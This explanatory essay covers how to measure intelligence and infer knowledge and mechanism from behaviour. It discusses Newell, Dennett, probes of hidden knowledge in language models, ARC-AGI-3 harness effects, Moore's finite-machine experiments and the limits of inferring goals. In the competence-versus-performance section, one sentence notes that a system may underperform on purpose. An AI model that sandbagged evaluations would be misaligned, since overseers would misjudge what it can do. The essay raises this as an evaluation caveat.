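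A test score does not reveal a system's priors, its experience or the generalisation difficulty of the task. An evaluator has to know what was in the system before training to work out the priors. Working out the other two requires knowing what the training consisted of and how closely the test resembles it. *Computational principles of intelligence* (2020), which defines intelligence as the capacity to create new knowledge or skills to solve a task, has a similar requirement. It suggests that an evaluator can meet it by having access to the training data or by supplying the data. Outsiders can seldom do either for the leading language models. Even with full access, correcting the score for these quantities would be approximate because the correction, like a universal intelligence score, depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed exactly.

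This correction can reverse a ranking based on the use of knowledge. A student who needed years of drilling to learn 60 facts and now uses all of them is highly intelligent by Rosenbloom and colleagues' definition, but the years of drilling lower her score on Chollet's measure.

### Knowledge inferred from behaviour

In the 100-question example, we stipulated how many facts each person knew. In practice we have to find this out, and doing so at the knowledge level seems circular. Newell defines knowledge as whatever we can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. If we infer what an agent knows by assuming that it acts rationally, we can hardly credit it with intelligence for acting rationally on that knowledge.

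Dietterich illustrates this inference with the cartoon cat Garfield, who opens the refrigerator and eats everything in it. His behaviour would be rational if he wanted food and knew the refrigerator contained some, if he wanted to gain as much weight as possible, or if he believed the refrigerator would explode unless he ate its contents. It fits all three explanations, and we dismiss the third because of what we know about refrigerators. The method also makes agents look more orderly than they are. Dietterich notes that the inferred knowledge will always be consistent and the inferred goals will never conflict, because an agent has effectively resolved any internal conflict by the time it acts.

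This tidiness is a serious problem for a measure of intelligence. If we apply the method strictly to the 100-question test, A, B and C all appear to know 60 facts and to use every one. By the same reasoning, every system would be perfectly intelligent. To give B a lower mark than A, we need evidence of B's knowledge other than the answers we are marking. People often have such evidence. One of Newell's examples of everyday talk is "If you know that 2 + 2 = 4, why did you write 5?" The question makes sense only if the speaker has other grounds for thinking that the person knows the answer, such as an earlier test, a test with no time limit or a record of what the person was taught. For a machine, the grounds might also be an inspection of its internal states. Experiments on language models use several of these kinds of evidence to look for knowledge that a model has but does not express.

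Newell's account does give some protection against circularity. Knowledge is about the world, and the observer can usually see the same world as the agent. The observer works out the agent's goals, which tend to be stable, and predicts what the agent will do next by imagining what to do in its place. That prediction can turn out wrong. If Garfield is full and leaves a plate of lasagne alone, we can drop the idea that he wants to gain as much weight as possible. However, more observation will not settle every case, and a theorem about inferring goals from actions limits what it can establish.

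The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a similar method, which he called the *intentional stance*. In the passage that Young and West quote from his 1987 book, the observer first decides to treat the object as a rational agent. The observer then works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what desires it ought to have. Finally, the observer predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. This method avoids the crudest form of circularity because the observer infers the beliefs from the agent's situation, not from the behaviour in question.

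The intentional stance doesn't help us distinguish A from B, though. Suppose both took a course that covered all 100 facts. Taking the intentional stance, we would expect both to know every fact and score 100. Their scores of 60 show that we were wrong about both, but not that A never took in 40 of the facts while B took them in and failed to recall them.

Newell thought that he and Dennett were describing the same class of systems. But he read Dennett as attributing the levels to the observer who adopts the stance, and he disagreed, because he considered them real features of the agent, "not just a point of view". Young and West find Dennett's position less clear, since he resists the idea that the stance is merely a way of finding things out but seems unwilling to say that it is more than that.

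Although Newell is a realist about knowledge, he characterises it entirely by what it does and denies that any single physical structure is an agent's knowledge. The agent instead has data and processes that together let it act as if it had the knowledge. A record that no process in the system could read, like an adding program's unused tally of the day's sums, would not count as knowledge. B's 40 unused facts do count, provided B could produce them with a hint, more time or a second attempt.

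## Language models that know more than they show

Native English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday", although they know that the past tense is "swam". The linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence and performance covers such slips. *Competence* is what a system knows, the internal rules and states that explain an ability. *Performance* is what the system does when a situation calls for that ability, and it also depends on memory, attention and other practical limits. In the 100-question example, test-taker B had the competence to answer every question but scored only 60.

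A person or system can fail a task because of missing knowledge or because a practical limit prevents the use of existing knowledge. English speakers who don't know Mandarin can't follow a Mandarin sentence, but they can also lose track of a long English sentence with several nested clauses, because they run out of working memory even though they know the grammar. A system may also underperform on purpose, in which case its score understates what it can do.

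### Obstacles in the test

When psychologists showed babies puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air, the babies stared longer at the floating ones. This suggests that babies expect unsupported objects to fall, and that they drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands rather than because they know nothing about gravity. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers should allow for such limitations when they compare people with machines. They can give the machine a human limitation, give people a machine's limitation, or adapt the task to each.

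Most of Firestone's examples involve neural networks that label pictures. Changes too small for people to see can make a network label a photograph of a cat a dog. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would still fool networks fitted with a simulated retina. The altered cats also looked doglike to people, who called them dogs when they saw them only briefly. Networks also label some meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance.

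Adapting the task to networks removed another apparent difference between them and people. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks below a critical size. Networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually, but they were tested on patches taken from experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues tested networks on patches selected for networks, they found the same sharp drop.

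A sympathetic observer could use the distinction to excuse any failure by blaming the test. The observer should therefore name an obstacle that an experimenter can remove, and the score should rise when it is gone. Removing an obstacle does not always raise the score. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone sees a similar case in experiments by Kim and colleagues, who trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. All nine scored at or near chance, and none of the usual obstacles seemed to explain the failure.

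Success after removing an obstacle is stronger evidence than continued failure, because a failure could always be due to another obstacle that nobody has thought of. A baby who stares at a floating object, for example, has shown some expectation about falling. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies this distinction between success and failure to language models, where the obstacle may be in the software that runs the test.

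### One model, two kinds of memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out how each game works and what counts as winning. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7% with one *harness* and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and turns during a test.

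The harnesses differed in what Astra could carry from one request to the next. Astra's weights stay fixed during a game, so it can use what it worked out earlier only if that is included in its input. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote, which were dense and precise. For example, "rotate=(49,18)" recorded the location of a control. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize could not read, and used *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it.

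ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for how much reasoning the model does.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different rows. When the setting is the same, the gap between runs with and without the adapter ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort. Astra did much better with the adapter and reasoning set to "none" than without the adapter at maximum effort. The adapter runs also cost less at every setting. ARC Prize changed the preserved reasoning and the compaction together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

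The 99.9% score is good evidence that Astra can work out the rules of a game, because the adapter preserves what Astra works out but does not work out the rules itself. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, so it did not succeed by trying everything. The lower scores with the Standard harness therefore reflect, at least in large part, difficulty in retaining what Astra had discovered, since the knowledge available to it on a given move depended on what the harness returned.

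The title of TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the point, because the harness could not have scored 99.9% without a model capable of learning the games. But 62.7% is not the score of Astra alone. Russell and Subramanian's agent programs rely on an internal state, and here the harness stores part of that state between requests. The agent playing the game is therefore the model together with its harness, and both scores measure that combination.

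We can still compare models by giving them the same harness, and ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness for this purpose. OpenAI gave the 99.9% figure for Astra in its launch announcement, and TNW found that many people had compared it with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

Which harness is fairer depends on what is being tested. The human players had no scratch pad, but they could remember their reasoning between moves. By Firestone's principle, the adapter is therefore the better test of whether Astra can learn unfamiliar games as people do. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should also succeed with the Standard harness. This is reasonable if knowing what to write down is part of the ability under test, but then we cannot tell from a low score whether the model failed to understand the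 game or failed to take good notes.

### Answers a model can recognise but hardly ever produces

In other cases, the obstacle seems to lie within the model. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, investigated whether language models store facts that they do not express. Marking a single answer is a crude way to find out, because the answer can change with the wording of the question or the method of choosing each word. They instead define knowledge of a fact by how well the model ranks possible answers:

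*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

If *K* is 1, every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one. *K* depends on how researchers get scores from the model. *External* methods use only the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, such as the probability of producing an answer or of judging a proposed answer correct. *Internal* methods can also use the model's activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal method gives a clearly higher average *K* than any external method.

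One of the questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Google's Gemma 2 model, with 9 billion weights, gave these scores:

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of judging it correct | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
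| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma would usually answer "BMW". The internal scores rank both correct answers first, although "Volvo" is only narrowly ahead of "BMW Group". A *K* of 1 depends only on the order of the answers, so it does not require confidence in any of them.

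Gekhman and colleagues got the internal scores from a linear probe, which they trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They tested it on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, using three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was missing. A fourth model graded the answers.

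The probe beat every external method for all three models and all four types of question. On average, its *K* was 40% higher than the best external method's. This is a relative difference, so if the external method ranked half the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama 3.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count, which also required that the model never produced a rewording of the answer and gave the answer a probability below 1%.

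The probe could not have learned who makes the B58 from its training, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on other facts and removed overlaps with the test questions. It also probably did not just favour answers to which the model gave low probability. Its correct training examples were the model's preferred answers, and its incorrect ones came from sampling that favoured unusual answers, so a probe that had learned to rank answers by probability would have ranked a never-sampled answer low. The probe might still have picked up general cues, such as whether an author's name suits the language of a book's title, which would help it rank answers even if the model had not stored the particular fact.

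Some of this knowledge was useful in practice. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. The researchers tested only one wording of each question, did not check whether the models knew related facts, and lacked the resources to test larger models.

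### Internal signals and behaviour during training

A model may also acquire information during training that does not show in its behaviour. In an August preprint, *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) studied this in a small transformer with 30 million weights. The model is a *recurrent-depth* network, which passes its internal state through the same four layers repeatedly before it answers. It learned to follow chains of relations in an invented world, a task like naming the employer of the sister of Ann's neighbour. That chain has three links, or *hops*.

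Lam-Muir trained one copy on queries written in opaque symbols and another on the same kind of queries written in English-like sentences. Each copy moved on to longer chains after exceeding 95% accuracy on unfamiliar queries. The symbolic copy took 70 epochs, the study's unit of training time, to master three-hop queries. The verbal copy took 13,055 epochs, but then mastered four-hop queries in 8. During the three-hop stage, it never answered more than 3 of 40 four-hop test queries correctly, and at the end of that stage it answered none.

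Lam-Muir points out that these scores cannot establish that the four-hop ability was building up unseen. The verbal copy might have built up machinery that it later reused, or it might have learned four-hop queries quickly for some other reason.

Probes found some information about answers that the models were not yet giving. On queries that the symbolic copy had not yet answered correctly, a probe identified the future answer among 40 possibilities 10.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% both for a probe on an untrained network and for a method based only on how common each answer was. In the verbal copy, the probe was right 5.6% of the time, compared with 4.8% for the frequency method. The symbolic result is fairly convincing, but the verbal copy's advantage of less than one percentage point is very small. The probes also made no correct predictions for about half of the possible answers.

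Lam-Muir could not determine whether the signal grew during training. The probe covered only queries the model still got wrong, so queries dropped out as the model learned them, and a rise or fall in the signal might reflect a change in which queries remained. The study covers one artificial world and one kind of network, and it includes no causal interventions to test whether the models used the information. It gives an example of information appearing before correct behaviour, but does not explain how the ability developed.

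### Contents that a model can put to many uses

Interventions can show which tasks a model uses a piece of information for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) intervened on Claude models, which are made by their employer, Anthropic. For each word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of activity that, on average across 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to produce it, immediately or later. They call combinations of a few of these patterns the *J-space*, after the Jacobian, a mathematical tool used in the calculation. At any moment, the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

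In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The J-space contained "spider", although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, they replaced "France" with "China", and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Several processes could evidently use the same internal content, as in the "global workspace" theory of the human brain, where a shared channel makes information available to many specialised systems.

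Other processes used related information without relying on the J-space. Given a passage in Spanish, the model could name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. The word "Spanish" was readable in the J-space during all three tasks. Replacing it with "French" changed the language the model named and changed the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

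The task also affected whether information about line length appeared in the J-space at all. When the model continued a passage, it broke the lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When it was asked how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear, and it answered 46. Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65. The same replacement did not change where the model broke its lines. The model seems to have had the information in both cases but moved it into the J-space only when the task required reporting the information or reasoning with it.

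Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed the most active J-space contents throughout a text. The model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

These experiments identify some of the contents that a model can use flexibly, but not all of them. In the larger test behind the France example, only 76 of 192 replacements made the expected answer the model's first choice, and doubling the strength of the replacements raised this to 101. Replacements worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that their method may represent those numbers badly. The method also misses concepts that don't match a single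 item in the model's vocabulary. A concept's absence from the J-space is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot use it.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models, though outsiders have had some involvement. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that the paper changed partly in response to their queries. Anthropic has also released code for applying the method to open models, and *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on one of them.

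### Does the knowledge belong to the model?

A critic might object that a model doesn't know a fact that only a probe can read. A spy who intercepts a coded message but lacks the key has the information without knowing what the message means, and the probe is like a key that someone else holds. Under Newell's definition, too, information counts as knowledge only if some process within the system could extract it.

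Some evidence from Gurnee and colleagues supports the critic. They built a different kind of probe for unspoken intermediate concepts, such as the country in a two-step question, and split its pattern into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 10–15% of the pattern's variation, but replacing it redirected the answer in 61% of cases. Replacing the outside part did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the J-space contents fixed. The model was therefore not reasoning with most of what the probe detected.

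The objection is weaker against Gekhman and colleagues, because it assumes that the model cannot use the hidden facts. Their definition compares the internal method with every possible external method, but they could test only three external methods. Asking a model to judge a proposed answer revealed more knowledge than measuring how likely it was to produce that answer. The knowledge that such questions bring out clearly belongs to the model. The three methods failed to bring out the rest, but another method, such as a better question, might.

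The Spanish example also shows that whether a model uses the same content can depend on the task. The model relied on the "Spanish" pattern in the J-space to name the language, but the pattern made no apparent difference when the model continued the passage. A claim about a model's available knowledge therefore has to specify the task and the conditions, including the harness.

A probe alone does not show that knowledge is available to the model, so how we rate models can depend on what we count as knowledge, even when their answers stay the same. Llama's preferred answers to the factual questions were correct 22.1% of the time, and Gemma's 22.7%. If everything the probe could read counts as knowledge, Gemma appears to leave far more of its knowledge unused than Llama does, and would be the less intelligent of the two on these questions by Rosenbloom and colleagues' definition. If only what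 the models can express counts, that reason for ranking Gemma lower disappears.

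## Can behaviour identify the mechanism behind it?

The studies of hidden knowledge in language models relied on access to the models' activations. Researchers without such access often try to infer a mechanism from behaviour. A short argument concludes that this cannot work:

1. The evidence is a record of inputs and outputs.
2. More than one mechanism would produce any such record.
3. Nothing else in the evidence favours one of these mechanisms over the others.
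4. Therefore, behaviour does not identify the mechanism.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The easiest premise to defend is that several mechanisms fit any record of behaviour, and two tiny machines are enough to illustrate it.

### Two machines that never disagree

Both machines receive a string of ones and zeros, one digit at a time. After each digit they report whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.

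One machine has two states, Even and Odd. It starts in Even, and each 1 switches it to the other state. The other has four states, numbered 0 to 3. It starts in state 0, and each 1 moves it to the next state, or from 3 back to 0. A 0 leaves either machine in its current state. The four-state machine outputs "even" in states 0 and 2 and "odd" in states 1 and 3.

| Digit received | (start) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
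|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Two-state machine | Even | Odd | Even | Even | Odd | Even | Odd |
| Four-state machine | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Report from both | even | odd | even | even | odd | even | odd |

The two machines give the same answer for strings of any length. The second machine's state is the remainder after dividing the number of ones by 4, and because 4 is even, that remainder is odd exactly when the number of ones is odd. If both machines take one tick per digit, timing them won't distinguish them either.

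But the four-state machine holds information that the two-state machine lacks. It is in state 2 after two ones and in state 0 after four, so anyone who could see its state could tell whether the number of ones was a multiple of four. The two-state machine is in Even both times, so no probe of its state could distinguish the two cases.

The extra information has no effect on the reports. Changing the state from 0 to 2 would leave every later report the same. However, the information would matter to an engineer who wanted a machine that signals every fourth input. She could convert the four-state machine by relabelling its outputs, but she would have to add states to the other machine.

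We can add unused states to any machine in this way, so the premise is true of every record. Some alternatives differ much more than these two, such as column addition and counting on, or the lookup table that the philosopher Ned Block imagined holding a conversation.

### What a finite test can establish

The odd-even machines give the same output for every possible input, but no observer can try every input. A finite test therefore cannot determine which policy the system has or which mechanism produces it.

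Edward Moore studied this problem in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). He considered finite-state machines whose insides the experimenter cannot see. He proved that, after any finite experiment on a machine, there are other machines that would have given the same results, though a further experiment could tell them apart from it. For example, a test of 1,000 digits could not distinguish a machine that always tracks odd and even correctly from one that does so for 1,000 digits and then reports "even" for ever.

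That machine has to count the digits it receives, which takes about 2,000 states, so an experimenter who knows that the box has far fewer states can rule it out. In general, if two machines with *n* and *m* states ever give different outputs when started afresh, they do so within *n* + *m* − 2 digits. To prove this, we can group all the states of both machines by their output, then repeatedly split any group in which the same next digit takes different states to different groups. The splitting ends once a round creates no new group, and there cannot be more groups than states.

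For the two odd-even machines, the limit is four digits, so trying all 16 strings of four digits would prove that their outputs never differ. If an unknown box has at most 10 states, trying all 1,024 strings of ten digits will show whether it always reports odd and even correctly. If the box has at most 30 states, the experimenter would need to try more than a billion strings.

This number is hard to reduce without knowing more about the box. A machine with 12 states can track odd and even perfectly unless the first ten digits match a secret code, in which case all its later reports are wrong. An experimenter who tried 1,023 of the 1,024 possible openings could still miss the code.

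Passing such a test establishes the policy but not the mechanism, since a box with at most four states could be either of our machines. But if the experimenter knows that the box has at most two states, it must have one for odd and one for even, and switch between them on every 1. Moore proved that, for machines that can get from any state to any other, the smallest machine with a given behaviour is unique apart from the names of its states. A tight enough limit on size can therefore determine how the states are connected, but not whether they are physically voltages or the positions of a lever.

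These tests require the experimenter to restart the box before each string. Without restarts, we may be unable to work out which state the machine started in, even if we know its full design. Moore proved that this can happen even when each pair of states can be distinguished by some experiment. Suppose a machine starts in A, B or C, which look identical from outside. Pressing 0 moves A and C to D, where a lamp comes on, and moves B to A. Pressing 1 moves A and B to C, and moves C to D. If we press 0 first, we can no longer distinguish a start in A from a start in C, and if we press 1 first, we can no longer distinguish A from B.

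*Inexhaustible uncertainty* likens this result to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics. The result affects psychologists more than AI researchers because psychologists cannot return a person to the state they were in before the first question, while AI researchers can usually restart a program or run several copies.

### Adding response times to the evidence

The argument depends on the evidence containing only inputs and outputs, but psychologists usually record response times as well. In the 1970s, they disagreed about whether evidence that included response times could show what mental images are. When someone imagines a letter, the mind might hold something like a picture, made of filled and empty dots, or it might hold *propositions*, which are abstract statements about the letter's lines, lengths and angles.

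Cooper and Shepard showed people a tilted letter and asked whether it was normal or a mirror image. People took longer when the letter was further from upright, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. But Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that such results can test a claim about a representation only together with a claim about the processes that operate on it.

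Anderson described two models of the task. In the picture model, the mind turns the array of dots by a small angle at a time until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored letter. In the propositional model, some propositions give the letter's orientation, and the mind changes that angle a little at a time. A letter tilted by 60 degrees takes six steps of 10 degrees in both models. They predict the same response times if their steps take equally long.

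Anderson argued that assuming a mind changes a number in small, slow steps is no more arbitrary than assuming it turns a picture that way. He was replying to the possible objection that a mind working with numbers could subtract 60 all at once.

He also gave a general proof. Suppose a function *f* pairs each representation in one model with a different representation in another, and its inverse *f*⁻¹ goes back the other way. If the original model uses a process *T* to change one representation into another, the second model can use

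*T*\* = *f* ∘ *T* ∘ *f*⁻¹

The second model translates its representation into the first model's format, applies the first model's process and translates the result back. A similar translation lets it produce the same final response as the first model. The two models go through corresponding steps in the same order, so they also take the same time, provided the second runs fast enough to make up for the translation.

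The pairing guarantees that one model can mimic the other, but a model can sometimes mimic another without it. For example, the two-state machine produces the same outputs as the four-state machine, even though nothing in it corresponds to the difference between states 0 and 2.

### Objections to the mimicry argument

In *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), Hayes-Roth argued that Anderson's theorem does not support the conclusions Anderson drew from it. He rejected the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. He also denied that a propositional model is as credible as an image model just because it can account for data that supported the image model. In his view, different representations can lead to qualitatively different performance.

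Zenon Pylyshyn, who published a reply to Anderson in 1979, favoured what he called *relative complexity evidence*. Researchers compare how difficult a system finds different problems and ask which computational theory's steps would produce that pattern. According to Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Pylyshyn considered this the main evidence for choosing between such theories.

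Suppose that rotating an array of dots takes the same time whichever letter it depicts, but translating the array into propositions takes longer when the letter has more lines. Someone who relied on the translation would be slower with complicated letters. If people aren't slower, a defender of the propositional model has to assume that the translation speeds up for complicated letters by exactly enough to offset the extra lines. One such assumption may be tolerable, but a theory that needs a new one for every experiment is hard to believe.

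Anderson partly agreed. He accepted that we could reject a model as too complex if its simplest process really were the full translation there and back. But every example he had examined had a simpler process, such as changing the angle directly. He also accepted that knowledge of the brain might rule out some of the speeds a model needs, but he thought nobody yet knew enough to do so.

Evidence about the effect of complexity was also hard to interpret at the time. Cooper and Podgorny asked people to recognise polygons with between 6 and 24 points, and found that the number of points did not affect response time. This suggested that people compare whole shapes at once. But the incorrect versions of the more complex polygons also had more points out of place, so people could detect them by remembering a smaller share of the shape. Anderson suggested creating the incorrect versions by moving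 the same number of points by the same amount in every polygon.

Buller argues that timing evidence can decide between theories only if each kind of computational step corresponds to a particular kind of brain process. If different brain processes could carry out the same step on different occasions, the step need not take a similar time on each. Response times still add to the evidence, but inferring a mechanism from them requires assumptions about the hardware.

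### One at a time or all at once

The interpretation of a famous memory experiment depends heavily on these assumptions. Sternberg (1966) showed people a list of one to six digits, then a single digit, and asked whether it had been on the list. Response times rose linearly with the length of the list, which suggests that people check the digits one at a time. The digit's position in the list made no difference to response times, which suggests that people finish checking the list even after finding a match.

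The psychologist James Townsend showed, in work that began in the late 1960s, that a mind checking all the digits at once can produce the same times as a *serial* process, which checks one digit after another. If each check takes 40 milliseconds on average, a serial process takes an average of 120 milliseconds for three digits.

A *parallel* process starts all three checks together but divides a fixed amount of effort between them. With a third of the effort, each check would take 120 milliseconds on average. Because the times vary, the first check to finish takes only 40 milliseconds on average. The remaining two then get half the effort each, and the quicker one takes another 40 on average. The last check gets all the effort and also takes 40 on average, so the average total is again 120 milliseconds.

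These figures assume that the duration of a check follows an exponential distribution, so the time a check has already taken does not help predict how much longer it will take. The two processes then have the same average and spread of response times, so collecting more data from the same experiment will not distinguish them. *Cognitive Architectures*, a chapter of the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, uses Sternberg's experiment to show how psychologists can infer different processes from the same results.

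Townsend (1990) argued that serial and parallel processing "can (and should) be distinguished", in the words of the paper's full title. Townsend criticised many studies for drawing conclusions from weak experiments and discussed several more promising methods.

One way psychologists try to distinguish serial from parallel processing is to vary the number of targets. Suppose someone has to respond as soon as they find any target, and each check takes 40 milliseconds on average. With two targets, a serial process finds one on its first check, so it takes 40 milliseconds on average, the same as with a single target. A parallel process that runs both checks at full speed can respond as soon as either one finishes. If the checking times are exponentially distributed, this takes 20 milliseconds on average.

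If people respond faster to two targets, we can reject the simple serial process. If they don't, both processes remain possible, because a parallel process that divides its effort also takes 40 milliseconds. The experiment can rule out particular versions of the two processes, but a more complicated version of either could fit the result.

### Choosing the simplest explanation

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. If this preference is justified, simplicity is a reason to favour one mechanism over the others, and the argument fails.

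Buller discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. One program that does this calculates

(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*

Two programs calculate the same product, but one then adds *n* and the other adds (2*n* − *n*). They always give the same answer. Flanagan would accept either as an explanation of the computer's behaviour. Buller disagrees, because the programs go through different intermediate states and at most one can describe what the computer does.

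Simplicity favours the program that adds *n*. But simplicity is a good guide only if the programmer avoided pointless steps, and the programmer in Flanagan's story did not. Buller doubts that the brain avoids them either. He cites Sternberg's finding that people seem to go through the whole list even after finding the digit they are looking for. This point holds even if people check the digits in parallel, since the parallel process in our example also finishes every check before answering.

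Simplicity can also conflict with other reasonable standards, such as efficiency. Anderson noted that a theory with one kind of representation for both words and pictures is simpler because it needs only one set of psychological laws. But having several kinds may be more efficient. The programming language LISP originally stored everything in lists, and a later version, INTERLISP, added arrays and strings because lists were too slow for some jobs. On similar grounds, Anderson found it compelling that the mind would have three kinds of representation, one each for spatial information, sequences of words and abstract propositions. He thought such considerations might eventually show how many kinds there are, but not what each is like.

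### Goals, planning and the simplest pair

We explain a person's actions by what they want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that we cannot use behaviour to separate these two factors, even if we favour simple explanations.

They describe an agent by a *reward function* R, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair fits the agent's policy π if

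p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, π, so further observation cannot help. Even then, every reward function R fits, because there is a planner (a mapping from reward functions to policies) that ignores R and produces π.

Suppose Ann buys a tub of ice cream every evening, eats some of it, and throws away the rest the next morning. Several explanations predict exactly these actions, though most people would guess that she wants to eat less ice cream but has little self-control in the evening.

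| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed in familiar ways | Eating less ice cream is good | She wants to cut down but gives in every evening |
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | Always zero | She wants nothing and just behaves this way |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake |
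| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do anything else, and always makes the worst choice |
| The flawed planner, applied to the reverse of its reward | Eating less ice cream is bad | She wants the reverse of what we supposed, and pursues it backwards |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs *degenerate*. Asking Ann what she wants does not show which pair is correct, because her answers are also behaviour and each pair can account for them.

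Armstrong and Mindermann find that a preference for simplicity, measured by Kolmogorov complexity, does not eliminate these explanations, even if they seem contrived. Suppose the simplest pair that fits Ann's behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward gives a description of her policy, and takes perhaps 20 more bits. Another 20 might be enough to add "follow this policy whatever the reward". The indifferent pair then needs at most 1,040 bits, so it is always close to the simplest. Similar constructions work for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a short instruction, so the pair in the last row is about as simple as the one in the first.

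These results depend on the choice of programming language, as universal intelligence scores do, and someone could design a language in which the correct pair had the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. The restriction is sensible, although "short" is not precisely defined. The proof gives no reason to think that small differences in length would favour the correct pair.

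Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair most people would accept is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify how strong each human bias is in each situation, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle questions on which people disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann support this conjecture with examples but do not prove it. Even if it is wrong, simplicity gives us no clear way to tell the accepted pair from its reversal.

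Wrongly inferred goals could have serious consequences for anyone who relied on them. Whatever an AI assistant does to try to help Ann, its result will be at least half as bad as the worst possible result under some reward function that fits her behaviour. Here "bad" means how far the result falls short of the best attainable under that reward function.

The theorem also affects measures of intelligence that judge an agent by its own goals, such as Laird's, which equates intelligence with rationality. Ann is perfectly rational under the greedy pair and as irrational as possible under the anti-greedy one. Universal intelligence avoids this problem because each environment supplies the reward.

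### Assumptions that make the inference possible

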